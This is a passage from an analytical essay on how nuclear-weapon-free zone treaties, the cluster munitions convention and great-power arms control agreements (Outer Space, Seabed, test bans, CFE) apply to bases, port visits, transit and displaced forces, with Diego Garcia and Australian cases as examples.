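This position depends on British policy. The State Department wrote that the treaty would not apply to American operations "as long as the United Kingdom maintains the current situation". It recommended that the United States state its view of Diego Garcia when ratifying the protocols, but the United States has still not ratified them.

Russia declined to sign the protocols with the other nuclear-weapon states in April 1996, asked for clarification about Diego Garcia and signed that November. When it ratified them in 2011, it claimed its own exemption to match the British and American one. Kane and Opatowski report that Russia does not consider its no-use promise binding for territories that contain a nuclear-weapon state's military base, or for territories where another nuclear-weapon state considers itself exempt. The second condition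 fits Diego Garcia, but the first could also cover the territory of any African member that hosts such a base, even though that member had no part in the dispute.

### What the 2025 agreement gives Britain

Britain and Mauritius signed a treaty on 22 May 2025 to settle the dispute. Article 1 of the *Agreement between the Government of the United Kingdom of Great Britain* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2025) recognises Mauritius as sovereign over the whole archipelago, including Diego Garcia. Mauritius authorises Britain to exercise Mauritius's rights on the island for 99 years, with a possible 40-year extension, and Britain may let the United States operate the base jointly.

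An annex lists the powers Britain would have. British and American ships and aircraft would have "unrestricted access, basing and overflight". Britain would control the deployment of "lethal capabilities" and the storage of all goods, expressly including weapons. It would have to inform Mauritius quickly of an armed attack on another state launched directly from the base, but would not need permission. Neither the main articles nor this list of powers mentions nuclear weapons.

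British opponents of the agreement noticed the omission. In November 2025 the Conservative peer Baroness Goldie asked for reassurance that "unrestricted access" included nuclear-armed vessels and aircraft (Parallel Parliament, *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill Debate*, 2025). The UK Government (2026) told her in a letter on 8 January 2026 that Britain is not a party to the Treaty of Pelindaba but is bound by two of its protocols.

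Two provisions determine how the agreement fits with the African ban. Article 4 requires both governments to ensure that activities at the base comply with international law. Under Article 7, each government confirms that its existing obligations under other treaties do not conflict with the agreement. Those obligations continue, but neither government acquires duties under a treaty that it has not joined or that, for that government, does not apply to the islands.

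With this wording, Mauritius can assure its African partners that it is still bound by the ban, and Britain can assure the United States that Britain has taken on no new obligations. The two governments disagree about whether anyone may store a nuclear weapon on the island, but they do not have to address this until someone stores one there.

### A bomb in a bunker

Suppose the United States keeps a nuclear bomb in a bunker on Diego Garcia for a year. Who has broken the African ban? (A bomb aboard a visiting submarine would be a different matter, because the treaty lets each member decide whether to admit such visits.)

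While Britain controls Diego Garcia, stationing nuclear weapons there would probably not put any state in breach of the Treaty of Pelindaba, which makes Africa a nuclear-weapon-free zone. Britain and the United States hold that the island is not Mauritian territory and that the ban does not apply. Britain has also disclaimed any obligation there under the treaty's protocols, which the United States has not ratified.

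Le Mauricien's *Chagos : échéance initiale confirmée au mois prochain* (2026), however, reports that Mauritius's acting prime minister, Arianne Navarre-Marie, maintains that the archipelago is and always has been part of the republic. On that view, Mauritius already has a duty to prohibit nuclear weapons on Diego Garcia. But it cannot enforce a ban there, and it would be odd to hold it responsible for failing to stop something that another state prevents it from stopping. If Mauritius has not violated the treaty, Britain has not contributed to a violation. Mauritius could still object to Britain's presence on the island, which the International Court of Justice advised in 2019 that Britain should end. That objection would be about decolonisation, whether or not there were nuclear weapons on the island.

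After a transfer of sovereignty, any nuclear weapon stored at the US-UK base would clearly be on Mauritian territory. Mauritius's deputy prime minister, Paul Bérenger, said in January 2026 that nuclear weapons could not be stored there after the transfer. *The Telegraph* first published his statement, and the Bulgarian outlet Евроком reported it in *Мавриций забранява ядрените оръжия в базата на САЩ и Великобритания* (2026).

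If nuclear weapons stayed on the island, Mauritius would be the first state to face a legal problem. It could no longer argue that Britain had excluded it against its will, because it would have agreed to let Britain control the storage of weapons there. That agreement would not release Mauritius from the ban either. Under Article 30 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a later agreement with one state does not cancel duties owed to others under an earlier treaty. Mauritius would have to prohibit the weapons to meet its duty to the other African members, but it would also have promised Britain not to interfere with the base.

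Mauritius's strongest argument is that its promises under the ban and the base agreement are compatible. The power to control storage does not oblige Britain to store nuclear weapons, and Britain has agreed that the base will comply with international law. On this argument, Britain should use its power in a way that lets Mauritius keep the ban. This reading gives some meaning to the two governments' statement that the agreement does not conflict with their other obligations, and Bérenger's position seems to depend on a similar reading.

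Britain would reply that it never accepted the ban for these islands and that Article 7 of the 2025 agreement protects it from doing so by accident. But Britain also promised in the protocols not to contribute to a violation of the treaty by one of its members. If Mauritius breaks the treaty by tolerating the bomb, Britain contributes to the breach by running the bunker. Britain would have to rely on its 2001 declaration, which concerned the British Indian Ocean Territory and began by asserting a sovereignty that Britain would no longer have after the transfer. Britain could say that "that Territory" still means the same piece of ground, but the African states have the stronger argument. They are not parties to the 2025 agreement, so Article 7 cannot reduce Britain's obligations to them.

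Kane and Opatowski think the 2025 deal does not change the previous arrangements. This fairly describes how the base would run, but they do not address the loss of the main legal reason for treating the island as exempt.

Mauritius would have the heaviest duty of the three, although it would have the least control over the bomb. The United States, which owns the bomb, would have the lightest. Its 2011 argument, based on British sovereignty, would fail, but it could still rely on the fact that it never ratified the protocols. As a signatory, it must avoid acts that would defeat their purpose. Storing a nuclear weapon on a member's territory comes close to doing that, though a lawyer could argue that one bunker does not defeat a continental ban.

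Enforcement would have the same defect. According to the U.S. Senate document, members can bring complaints only against other members and parties to the territorial protocol, so they could not bring one against Britain or the United States. They could bring one against Mauritius, and the African commission that supervises the treaty could then request an international inspection with full access to Mauritian territory, but Britain would control who entered Diego Garcia. Mauritius could not respond by cancelling the lease, because the 2025 agreement allows it to terminate only for non-payment or for an armed attack on Mauritius, or certain threats of one. The two governments would handle other disputes by negotiation, without a judge.

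The African states could exempt the base by amending the treaty. According to the State Department, two thirds of the parties can adopt an amendment, and it binds all of them once a majority has ratified it. With the 43 parties that NTI lists, this means 29 votes and 22 ratifications. Stokes, in *US faces nuclear weapons ban on Chagos Islands*, writes instead that lifting the ban would require every signatory's approval. Even the lower threshold would be a lot to ask of governments that supported Mauritius's claim for decades and also wanted a continent without nuclear weapons.

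### Why Britain has not handed over the islands

The 2025 agreement is not in force. It takes effect only after both governments complete their internal procedures, which in Britain included passing legislation. The United States supported the deal when it was signed, but on 20 January 2026 President Trump called it an act of great stupidity. Within days British ministers had withdrawn the bill from a planned debate. According to Stokes, they did so after the Conservatives warned that the transfer might violate a 1966 treaty in which Britain and the United States agreed that Diego Garcia would remain British. By 14 April the government had dropped the bill, to the relief of an opposition peer quoted in Westminster Brief's *Diego Garcia Military Base and British Indian Ocean Territory Bill* (2026).

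The two governments kept talking, and in early November the new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, and his Mauritian counterpart, Navin Ramgoolam, agreed to draw up a shared plan by the end of the year, according to The Rio Times' *Mauritius and UK Set Year-End Chagos Plan* (2026). On 27 November Mauritius's foreign minister said his government would otherwise have to decide on "another course of action", as Asianet Newsable's *Mauritius Sets December Deadline for Chagos Archipelago Agreement Deal* (2026) reported.

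The evidence that the United States blocked the transfer to keep nuclear weapons on the island is thin. Timothy Walker, in the Institute for Security Studies' *Has Mauritius Lost Its Agency in the Chagos Deal?* (2026), links the American change of mind to a quarrel over Greenland and to Britain's refusal to let the United States attack Iran from the base. The nuclear argument has come mainly from British opponents of the deal. One of them, the Conservative MP Julian Lewis, asked about it in January (Lewis, 2026, *British Indian Ocean Territory & Treaty of Pelindaba*) and again on 19 October. The defence secretary, Wes Streeting, replied in October that Britain does not comment on the storage of nuclear weapons (allAfrica, *Londres veut un accord acceptable pour l'île, les États-Unis et le Royaume-Uni*).

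So far Diego Garcia fits the sceptic's second premise well. Two great powers kept a regional ban from applying to a base they valued, and a third then claimed a matching exemption. But the first two relied on British sovereignty over the island, which makes their exemption less secure than one written into the treaty. If sovereignty changed, the ban could come to apply there without any new promise from the United States.

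Even without a transfer, US access to Diego Garcia is not settled. The Institute for Security Studies notes that the US arrangements with Britain for the island expire in 2036.

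## Which activities a ban covers: stationing, transit, visits and propulsion

Even where a treaty clearly applies to a place, an outside power may be able to bring a nuclear weapon there, because drafters usually ban particular activities rather than the weapon's presence. The zone treaties ban stationing, which means keeping nuclear weapons in a place, and mostly let each member decide whether to allow transit and visits. For example, the African treaty bans storing a nuclear bomb in a bunker on Diego Garcia but does not ban having one aboard a submarine in the harbour, where it would be just as destructive.

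### What counts as stationing

Article 5 of the Treaty of Rarotonga, which covers the South Pacific, requires each member to prevent the stationing of any nuclear explosive device in its territory. But each member also "remains free to decide for itself" whether foreign ships may visit its ports and whether foreign aircraft may land at its airfields or cross its airspace. This permission makes no exception for ships and aircraft that carry nuclear weapons, so members may admit them.

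The treaty defines stationing as "emplantation, emplacement, transportation on land or inland waters, stockpiling, storage, installation and deployment". A nuclear-armed bomber may therefore land at an airfield if the host agrees, but its crew may not truck the missiles to a bunker. "Inland waters" presumably means rivers and lakes. If it included harbours, the permission for port visits would cover only ships without nuclear weapons, and the drafters would hardly have needed to include it.

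The African treaty, Pelindaba, leaves the same decisions to its members. The Central Asian treaty also lets members decide on transit by land, so a member could apparently allow a nuclear weapon to cross its territory by rail. Article 7 of the Bangkok Treaty, which covers Southeast Asia, lets each member decide on visits and transit "on being notified". Members may not transport nuclear weapons themselves, but they can admit foreign ships that carry them. Brent Stricker, a military law professor at the US Naval War College, is therefore not quite right when he writes that the treaty closed the loopholes for visits and transit.

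Latin America's Treaty of Tlatelolco does not mention transit. According to Kane and Opatowski, Latin American officials disagreed about whether to ban it, how far the territorial sea extended and how a ban would be enforced. The United States also argued that limits on transit through the Panama Canal would violate existing rights of passage. When negotiations on the law of the sea began in 1973, the Latin American governments postponed the question. The nuclear-weapon states have taken the treaty's silence to permit transit. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, notes that they do not accept that the treaty's large sea area limits their ships and aircraft. This position mattered in 1982, when British warships carried nuclear weapons to the South Atlantic.

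### Passage that a regional treaty cannot forbid

The members of a zone cannot ban all transit, because foreign ships have rights of passage under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea.

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, foreign ships have a right of innocent passage through a state's territorial sea without its consent. Their passage must be "continuous and expeditious" and must not harm the coastal state's peace, good order or security. The convention lists twelve activities that make passage non-innocent, such as practising with weapons, launching aircraft or collecting intelligence against the coastal state. The list does not include carrying nuclear weapons. Submarines must surface and show their flag, and aircraft in flight have no right of innocent passage. The coastal state may temporarily close particular areas for security reasons. It may order a warship that breaks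 its rules to leave, but it may not board a warship without the consent of the ship's government.

Ships have a stronger right, called transit passage, through straits used for international navigation, such as the Strait of Malacca. Submarines may stay submerged, aircraft may fly over, and the coastal states may not suspend passage. A similar right covers sea lanes through archipelagos. On the high seas, every state has freedom of navigation.

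These rights do not entitle a warship to enter a port or a bomber to land at an airfield. Members of a zone can therefore ban nuclear weapons from their harbours, airfields and the airspace above their land, but they cannot stop a nuclear-armed ship from sailing past.

Governments still disagree about whether a coastal state may demand notice before a foreign warship passes through its territorial sea. In 1989 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly declared that warships have the right of innocent passage "regardless of cargo, armament or means of propulsion", without notice or authorisation. China and many other coastal states hold that they may require notice or authorisation. Most nuclear-weapon states therefore oppose the words "on being notified" in the Bangkok Treaty. Article 7 of the treaty applies only to movements outside the rights of passage, so its text does not require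 a ship in innocent passage to notify anyone.

### Neither confirming nor denying

All five nuclear-weapon states refuse to disclose whether a particular ship carries nuclear weapons. This policy of neither confirming nor denying hides the weapons' location from an enemy, but also from the host country's voters. Morton Halperin, a former US defence official, told Congress in 1974 that the policy helped the American government work with foreign governments "to fool their own people". He said many governments would accept American nuclear weapons in their ports as long as their people did not find out.

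The policy does not prevent the host from complying with a zone treaty during a short visit, since armed and unarmed visits are equally lawful. It becomes a problem during a long stay, because whether the stay breaches the ban can depend on what is aboard, which the host may not know.

Some host countries choose not to ask whether visiting ships carry nuclear weapons. In 2009 an Australian senator asked Angus Houston, the head of Australia's armed forces, whether American ships in a joint exercise would be carrying them. Houston replied that the Americans would neither confirm nor deny it, and added, "We do not ask." Scappatura and Tanter (2026), in *Performing fealty in a nuclear alliance*, point out that he could have given a better answer, because in 1991 the United States had withdrawn tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for use in battle, from its surface ships, attack submarines and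 naval aircraft. Its policy is still not to deploy nuclear weapons on them, but it will not discuss any specific ship.

### One ship, three stays

Suppose a warship carrying one nuclear missile enters the main port of Halvia, the invented member of the South Pacific zone. Halvia knows about the missile and has invited the ship.

If the ship refuels and leaves after three days, it has made a visit, and Halvia has not broken the treaty.

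Suppose instead that the ship stays for three months. The treaty sets no maximum length for a visit, so whether this still counts as one probably depends on what the ship is doing. It is still visiting if it is waiting for a new propeller, but if it spends the three months on alert, ready to fire the missile from the harbour, "deployment" is a better description, and Halvia should have prevented it.

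Now suppose the ship leaves after three months, an identical one replaces it the same day, and this continues for years. Halvia could argue that the treaty bans the stationing of "any nuclear explosive device" and that no device has stayed longer than three months. Its neighbours would reply that a nuclear missile has been in the port every day for years, which is what the ban was meant to prevent. The neighbours have the better argument, because their reading fits the treaty's object and purpose. Their case is even stronger if Halvia has built workshops and magazines for the ships.

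The treaty's negotiating history partly supports Halvia. Several governments warned during the negotiations that unlimited port visits could become stationing in practice, and they worried about the "duration and pattern" of the visits. Scappatura and Tanter, citing the political scientist Michael Hamel-Green, write that the negotiators left the length and character of visits undefined at Australia's prompting, to protect its nuclear cooperation with the United States. Halvia could argue that the negotiators considered a time limit and rejected it. But the lack of a time limit doesn't make every stay a visit just because the host calls it one.

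### Bombers in northern Australia

Australia, a member of the South Pacific zone and an ally of the United States, has spent several years preparing its Tindal air base for American B-52 bombers. A 2022 briefing note released by the Australian Department of Defence (2026) lists a parking apron for six bombers, costing about 25 to 100 million US dollars. The plans also include an American operations centre, a maintenance section and fuel storage. According to *B-52s Deploy for Bomber Task Force to Upgraded Australia Base* (Gordon, 2026), B-52s landed at the upgraded base around the start of September 2026.

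The United States converted 30 of its B-52 bombers to carry only conventional weapons, to meet the limits of New START, its last nuclear arms treaty with Russia. As of early 2026, 46 B-52s that can carry nuclear cruise missiles remained in service. New START and its limits expired that February.

In 2023 an Australian senator asked whether basing six B-52s at Tindal amounted to stationing. The answer, in papers released by the Australian Department of Defence (2025), was that the bombers "are not based" at Tindal but visit "on a rotational basis". The government adds that a nuclear-capable aircraft is not necessarily armed, that the treaty does not prevent visits and that Australia respects the American policy of neither confirming nor denying. (Some of the papers also state that the Non-Proliferation Treaty bans stationing in Australia. Kane and Opatowski explain that it does not, as long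 as the nuclear-weapon state keeps control of the weapons, so the ban rests on Rarotonga alone.)

The government's emphasis on rotation is odd, because the treaty bans stationing nuclear explosives, not bombers. If the B-52s carry no nuclear weapons, they could stay at Tindal indefinitely without breaching it. The distinction between basing and visiting matters only if the aircraft might be nuclear-armed. Australia's best defence would be to state that they are not, but it can't do so while it defers to the American policy. Scappatura and Tanter, strong critics of the arrangement, say they are not suggesting that the United States is storing nuclear weapons in Australia or operating nuclear-armed aircraft there.

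They have a good argument that the secrecy goes further than it needs to. The senators had also asked whether the visiting bombers would be *capable* of carrying nuclear weapons, and the government treated the answer as equally sensitive. But under New START the United States told Russia which of its B-52s were nuclear-capable, and the external differences between those and the others are public.

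Monique Cormier, a law professor at Monash University, considers the line between transit and stationing "open to a lot of interpretation". She is more confident about launching nuclear weapons from Australia, which would "almost certainly" be unlawful because it would be a clear example of deployment. Her comments appear in Declassified Australia's *Australia's Secret Embrace of U.S. Nuclear Planning* (2026), whose author works for a group that campaigns for the abolition of nuclear weapons. If Cormier is right, a nuclear-armed bomber may stop at Tindal on its way elsewhere but may not attack from Australia. This distinction would be difficult to apply to a bomber that takes off from Tindal and fires its missile over the open ocean.

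A host country can obtain stricter conditions than the treaty requires. Around 1980 the United States wanted to fly B-52s over northern Australia for training and to stage surveillance flights through Darwin. Malcolm Fraser's government insisted that the bombers be "unarmed and carry no bombs". The Nautilus Institute (2025) describes the negotiations as intense and protracted. Fraser also had the United States make the condition public, and the next government kept the condition. The missions wound down by 1991, and later governments did not ask for the same terms.

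This is modest evidence against the sceptic's second premise, that great powers consent only to rules that do not cover the military options they value. The long negotiation suggests that the United States valued its ambiguity, but it gave up that ambiguity to get the flights. It gave up little military capability, since surveillance and training flights do not need nuclear weapons.

American submarines will soon provide a second case. Under AUKUS, a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, four submarines under American command will operate in rotation from a base near Perth from 2027, as Space War's *US submarine group to arrive in Australia this year* reported in June 2026. Vince Scappatura expects the rotation to amount to basing them there. They are attack submarines, which carry no nuclear weapons under current American policy, so the ban does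 not restrict their stay. If the United States put nuclear missiles back on such submarines, the rotation would closely resemble Halvia's.

### New Zealand and Palau

New Zealand, in the same zone as Australia, made the opposite choice. Its Labour government, elected in 1984, banned nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships. In early 1985 it refused a visit by the American destroyer *Buchanan* because the United States would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons and New Zealand could not otherwise satisfy itself that it did not. The South Pacific states were still negotiating their treaty at the time. The treaty let each member decide whether to allow visits, so both Australia and New Zealand could join.

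Parliament put the policy into law with the *New Zealand Nuclear Free Zone, Disarmament, and Arms Control Act 1987*, which also implements the Treaty of Rarotonga. The prime minister may approve a warship's visit only if satisfied that it will not be carrying a nuclear explosive device. The prime minister can reach that view from any available information, so the visiting navy does not have to disclose whether the ship carries nuclear weapons. Nuclear-powered ships may not enter New Zealand's internal waters. The Act does not restrict innocent passage through the territorial sea.

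In response, the United States withdrew its security obligations to New Zealand under ANZUS, the 1951 defence treaty between the two countries and Australia. Australia remained allied with both. No American warship visited New Zealand again until 2016.

The United States also lost access to an ally's ports, which it could have kept by declaring that a few ships carried no nuclear weapons. This is fairly strong evidence that it valued its policy of neither confirming nor denying their presence, probably because other allies might have asked for the same declaration. New Zealand's ban kept American ships out of its ports, but there is no sign that it changed which weapons they carried.

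Palau put a similar ban in its constitution, which took effect in 1981. Nobody may use, test, store or dispose of nuclear weapons in Palau unless three quarters of the voters in a referendum approve. This conflicted with Palau's proposed defence compact with the United States, which wanted to operate nuclear-capable and nuclear-powered ships and aircraft there. In repeated votes during the 1980s, majorities supported the compact but never reached three quarters. In 1992 Palauans amended the constitution so that a simple majority could approve the compact, and they approved it in 1993.

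In the compact, the American promises to Palau cover the same four activities that Palau's constitution restricts, and neither list mentions transit. This allowed the two sides to agree while the United States kept its right to bring in ships and aircraft without disclosing what they carry. Palau kept most of its ban's wording but lost the power to refuse visits, a power New Zealand had kept. Palau has since signed the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which aims to ban these weapons worldwide.

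### Why a naval reactor is not a nuclear weapon

Nuclear-powered submarines use heat from a reactor to drive their engines. The reactor cannot explode like a bomb, so a ban on nuclear explosive devices does not cover it. Stricker concludes that Australia can buy nuclear-powered submarines without violating the Treaty of Rarotonga, as long as they carry no nuclear weapons.

American and British submarines run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars its non-nuclear members from using nuclear material for explosives. It also requires them to place the nuclear material in their peaceful activities under safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Neither rule covers fuel for a warship, because propulsion is a military use but not an explosive one.

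Paragraph 14 of the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement (INFCIRC/153) lets a state withdraw nuclear material from safeguards while using it for a permitted military purpose, such as naval propulsion. The state must first inform the Agency and declare that the material will not go into weapons. The two then agree on an arrangement that identifies, as far as possible, when safeguards will not apply. The state must keep the Agency informed of the amount and composition of the material, and safeguards resume when it returns to peaceful use. The Agency does not approve the military activity or receive classified information about it.

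This carve-out depends on what a state uses the material for, which is hard for inspectors to verify while they cannot inspect it. A submarine's fuel may stay in its reactor for about thirty years.

When the AUKUS partnership began in 2021, no state had yet used the procedure. The three governments argue that Australia would be a safe first case. It would receive its reactors as sealed, welded units and has promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess used fuel for the submarines. Removing the fuel would disable the submarine and require special facilities. China argues that transferring weapons-grade uranium to a non-nuclear state violates the purpose of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and that all IAEA members should have a say.

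The critics' more convincing worry is that a state that enriches its own uranium could later declare a naval programme, withdraw material from safeguards under the same paragraph and keep it in a form much closer to a weapon. The strictness of the first arrangement therefore matters a great deal. In March 2023, Australia asked the IAEA to begin negotiating one. The American submarines that rotate through Perth do not need such an arrangement, because their fuel belongs to a nuclear-weapon state. Australia will need one before it takes over the first of its own submarines, which it plans to buy from 2032.

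### Fighting beside a state that has not joined

Countries that join a weapons ban face another problem if their great-power ally stays outside it. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bars its parties from using, producing, stockpiling or transferring weapons that scatter many small bomblets over a wide area, and from assisting anyone else in doing so. Britain and France have joined, but the United States, Russia and China have not. American allies feared that the rule against assistance would prevent their soldiers from serving in coalitions with American forces.

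Article 21 addresses this fear by allowing parties to cooperate and conduct military operations with non-parties that might use cluster munitions. A party still may not use them itself, or expressly request their use when the choice of munitions is "within its exclusive control". A British officer may therefore call for air support from an American aircraft carrying cluster bombs, and has probably not broken the convention if the pilot decides to drop them. The officer would break it by asking for cluster bombs when the choice of weapon was the officer's alone. Parties must also encourage other states to join and try to discourage them from using the weapons.

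The convention is less clear about whether a party may let a non-party store cluster munitions at a base on its territory. Those who say this is allowed point out that Article 21 permits cooperation and forbids only stockpiling by the party "itself". Australia took this view in its 2012 implementing law, which exempts visiting forces of non-parties that store the weapons at bases in Australia. Campaigners reply that providing the base is assistance, which the convention bans.

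The campaigners have the stronger case on long-term storage, because Article 21 was written to address a problem with joint operations, which have little to do with a peacetime depot. But the drafters could have prevented the dispute by adding one sentence. The Treaty of Rarotonga had expressly required its members to prevent stationing since 1985, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons later forbade its parties to allow "any stationing, installation, or deployment" of nuclear weapons on their territory.

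## Limits that great powers have accepted on their own forces

Other states wanted the regional bans and the cluster munitions convention, and asked great powers to respect them. Great powers have also negotiated limits on their own forces, mostly with one another. These negotiated limits are the best test of the sceptic's second premise, that great powers accept only treaties that leave out the military options they value. Nearly all of these treaties leave something out, such as a kind of test, half a continent or a type of launcher. That doesn't prove the premise, because what the treaties did cover may have been valuable too.

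### Antarctica, orbit and the seabed

The Antarctic Treaty (1959) bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests south of 60 degrees south. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France were among its twelve original signatories, and China joined in 1983. Their armed forces may still go there to support research. The treaty lets its leading members send observers into any station at any time. The same governments have rarely allowed such inspections where they keep weapons.

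The Outer Space Treaty (1967) forbids its parties to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth, install them on the Moon or station them in space in any other way. It does not forbid sending them through space. A long-range ballistic missile spends most of its flight above the atmosphere but comes back down without entering orbit, so the treaty did not restrict any existing missile.

The Soviet Union's fractional orbital bombardment system fell between a ballistic missile and an orbital weapon. Its rocket would put a warhead on an orbital path and bring it down before it had circled the Earth once. The warhead could approach the United States from the south, while most American warning radars faced north. In November 1967 the US defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the system did not breach the Outer Space Treaty because the weapon would not complete an orbit. His reading is debatable,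 since an object moving at orbital speed is arguably in orbit for as long as it stays up. The Soviet Union deployed the system from 1969 to 1983.

The Seabed Treaty (1971) bans nuclear weapons fixed to the ocean floor more than 12 nautical miles from the coast, but it does not cover submarines. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain joined at the start and China in 1991, but France never has.

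These three treaties fit the premise well. The superpowers already had submarines and underground silos, which did the job better than missiles fixed to the seabed or bombs in orbit that pass over their targets only at intervals. But states give up little when they close a place before anyone has forces there, and the rule may matter more later. In 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. Russia denied it, and that April it vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. If the American account is right, Russia now wants an option that the Soviet Union gave up in 1967.

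### Test bans

The Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water. American, British and Soviet negotiators had tried for a complete ban, but telling underground explosions from earthquakes required inspections, and they could not agree on how many each side would allow. They left underground tests legal as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing state's borders.

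The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground, and each conducted more tests after 1963 than before. The treaty therefore did little to slow weapons development, but it greatly reduced fallout, which the public had complained about. It also ended tests of the largest bombs. In 1961 the Soviet Union had exploded one of about 50 megatons (equivalent to 50 million tonnes of TNT), and nobody could contain an explosion of that size underground. France and China did not sign the treaty. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974, and China until 1980.

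The United States and the Soviet Union next agreed, in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty (1974), not to test nuclear weapons with yields above 150 kilotons, roughly ten times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither ratified it until 1990, but both said they would observe the limit. Each had to estimate the other's yields from seismic waves, and in the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of likely violations.

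Part of the problem was that the main Soviet test site, in Kazakhstan, lay on hard, old rock that carried seismic waves better than the ground under the American site in Nevada. Seismologists calculate an explosion's yield from the magnitude of these waves, which rises by roughly 0.8 for each tenfold increase in yield. If the rock in Kazakhstan added 0.3 to the magnitude, an analyst who applied the Nevada formula would overestimate a Soviet yield by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.8), or about 2.4, so a lawful test of 150 kilotons would look like one of more than 350.

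In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union each used their own instruments to measure a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. They then agreed on a new protocol with on-site measurements, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty entered into force in December 1990. The treaty's limit had always been precise, but for fourteen years neither side could measure the other's tests well enough to settle an argument about whether they exceeded it. A limit on computing power would depend on measurement in the same way.

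A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear test explosions. All five nuclear-weapon states signed it, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it.

### Conventional forces from the Atlantic to the Urals

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limits forces by area. The sixteen members of NATO and the six members of the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, signed it on 19 November 1990. Between the Atlantic and the Urals, each alliance could keep 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 20,000 artillery pieces, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The Soviet Union could hold about two thirds of its alliance's total. The parties had 40 months from the treaty's entry into force to destroy the excess or convert it to other uses, and inspectors could watch.

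The treaty's area left out North America, the Asian part of the Soviet Union and the corner of Turkey nearest Syria, Iraq and Iran. Inside the area, the treaty exempted weapons in factories, museums and research programmes, some vehicles of internal security forces, and anything in transit for up to seven days. It did not cover navies, because the negotiators' mandate was limited to land-based forces.

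By the time the Soviet Union signed the treaty, much of its equipment was no longer in the area. In July 1988 it had 141,780 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces west of the Urals. When it signed, it had about 68,000 there, including some whose status it disputed. By its own account, it had moved about 57,300 pieces east of the Urals, putting 36,500 into storage and sending the rest to military units. This was displacement, in which a state moves a restricted activity to a place or form that the treaty does not cover. It was legal because the Soviet Union had not yet signed.

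The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The CFE Treaty* (1991), which recommended ratification, gives several reasons for the move. The Soviet Union had announced cuts of its own and had agreed with Hungary, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Germany to withdraw its troops. But its defence establishment also wanted to escape the treaty's destruction requirements, and it largely did. US officials had predicted the Soviet Union would have to destroy some 100,000 pieces of equipment, but the final figure was about 23,000. The committee thought the only practical way to prevent this would have been to negotiate faster.

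The other signatories could hardly ask the Soviet Union to bring the tanks back. Instead, on 14 June 1991, it promised to destroy or convert at least 14,500 pieces of the equipment it had moved east of the Urals, and not to keep the equipment as a strategic reserve or store it so that it could return quickly. The promise was politically but not legally binding. NATO states could inspect every reduction west of the Urals, but *Reduction Years*, a history of how the parties carried out the cuts, explains that they could monitor those to the east only by satellite.

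Russia had until the end of 1995 to finish destroying the equipment. Six weeks before the deadline, a Russian general announced that Russia could not afford to finish, and said that weather and neglect had made the equipment useless anyway. In 1996 the parties accepted a new deadline of 2000. Before scrapping the weather-damaged vehicles, Russia was to display them with their hatches and engine covers open and let foreign experts examine them.

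Moving equipment east greatly reduced the number of weapons the Soviet Union had to destroy under the treaty. But the move also partly served one of the treaty's main aims, preventing a surprise attack in Europe, because tanks in Siberia could not take part in one. General John Galvin, NATO's military commander, told the Senate that the Soviet Union would need months to mobilise forces with the equipment it had stored in the east. The move would have defeated a treaty meant to reduce the world's stock of tanks, and the Soviet Union's Asian neighbours had no reason to welcome it.

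### Army divisions join the navy

The other dispute concerned equipment that never left Europe. The Soviet Union had reassigned three army divisions to naval command and set up a new coastal defence force. Together these units had 3,738 tanks, armoured vehicles and artillery pieces. Soviet officials said none of these counted, because the treaty did not cover naval forces. They also excluded 1,701 armoured vehicles belonging to the country's nuclear missile forces.

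The Soviet reading was weak. Article III of the treaty covers all equipment of the five types in the area unless it lists an exception, and it lists none for naval units. All 21 other signatories, including the Soviet Union's allies, rejected this reading. The Soviet defence minister, Dmitriy Yazov, told the American negotiator James Woolsey that the equipment might belong in a future treaty on naval forces. Woolsey answered that the United States would accept this "over my dead body".

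The other signatories had leverage because they had not yet ratified. In February 1991 Secretary of State James Baker announced that the President would not send the treaty to the Senate while the dispute lasted. In June the Soviet Union gave way on the numbers, making a legally binding promise to count the naval units' equipment under its ceilings and to cut a further 3,738 pieces. Of these, it could modify 753 armoured vehicles so that they no longer met the treaty's definition. It would destroy or convert half of the remaining 2,985 pieces inside the treaty area, withdraw the other half, and destroy a number equal to those withdrawn beyond the Urals.

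The Soviet military won concessions too. The naval units were exempt from routine inspections. Other parties could still request a visit, but the Soviet Union could refuse if it gave assurances. The missile forces kept their 1,701 vehicles outside the ceilings as internal security equipment. The Soviet Union also never had to admit that it had misread Article III.

### Who gave up what

The treaty's parties eliminated more than 72,000 pieces of equipment, according to *NATO Allies Suspend Participation in CFE Treaty* (Giveh and Kimball, 2023). At signature, the Warsaw Pact states had to remove 34,665 pieces and NATO 12,914. Most of NATO's share had belonged to East Germany, which had just become part of a NATO member. The United States expected to destroy nothing, because the treaty let it give equipment to allies, who would scrap their own older models. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee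 assured its colleagues that the treaty "imposes no real constraints on the United States". The sceptic can therefore cite the treaty's effect on the United States as support.

The Soviet Union is a counterexample because it accepted the CFE Treaty's limits on forces that were already in place, despite resistance from its generals. An encyclopedia entry, *CFE Treaty*, argues that this outcome would have been inconceivable if the Cold War had not been nearly over. The objection has some force, since the Soviet Union was leaving Eastern Europe anyway, but withdrawal alone would not have required it to destroy tanks or admit foreign inspectors to bases on its own soil.

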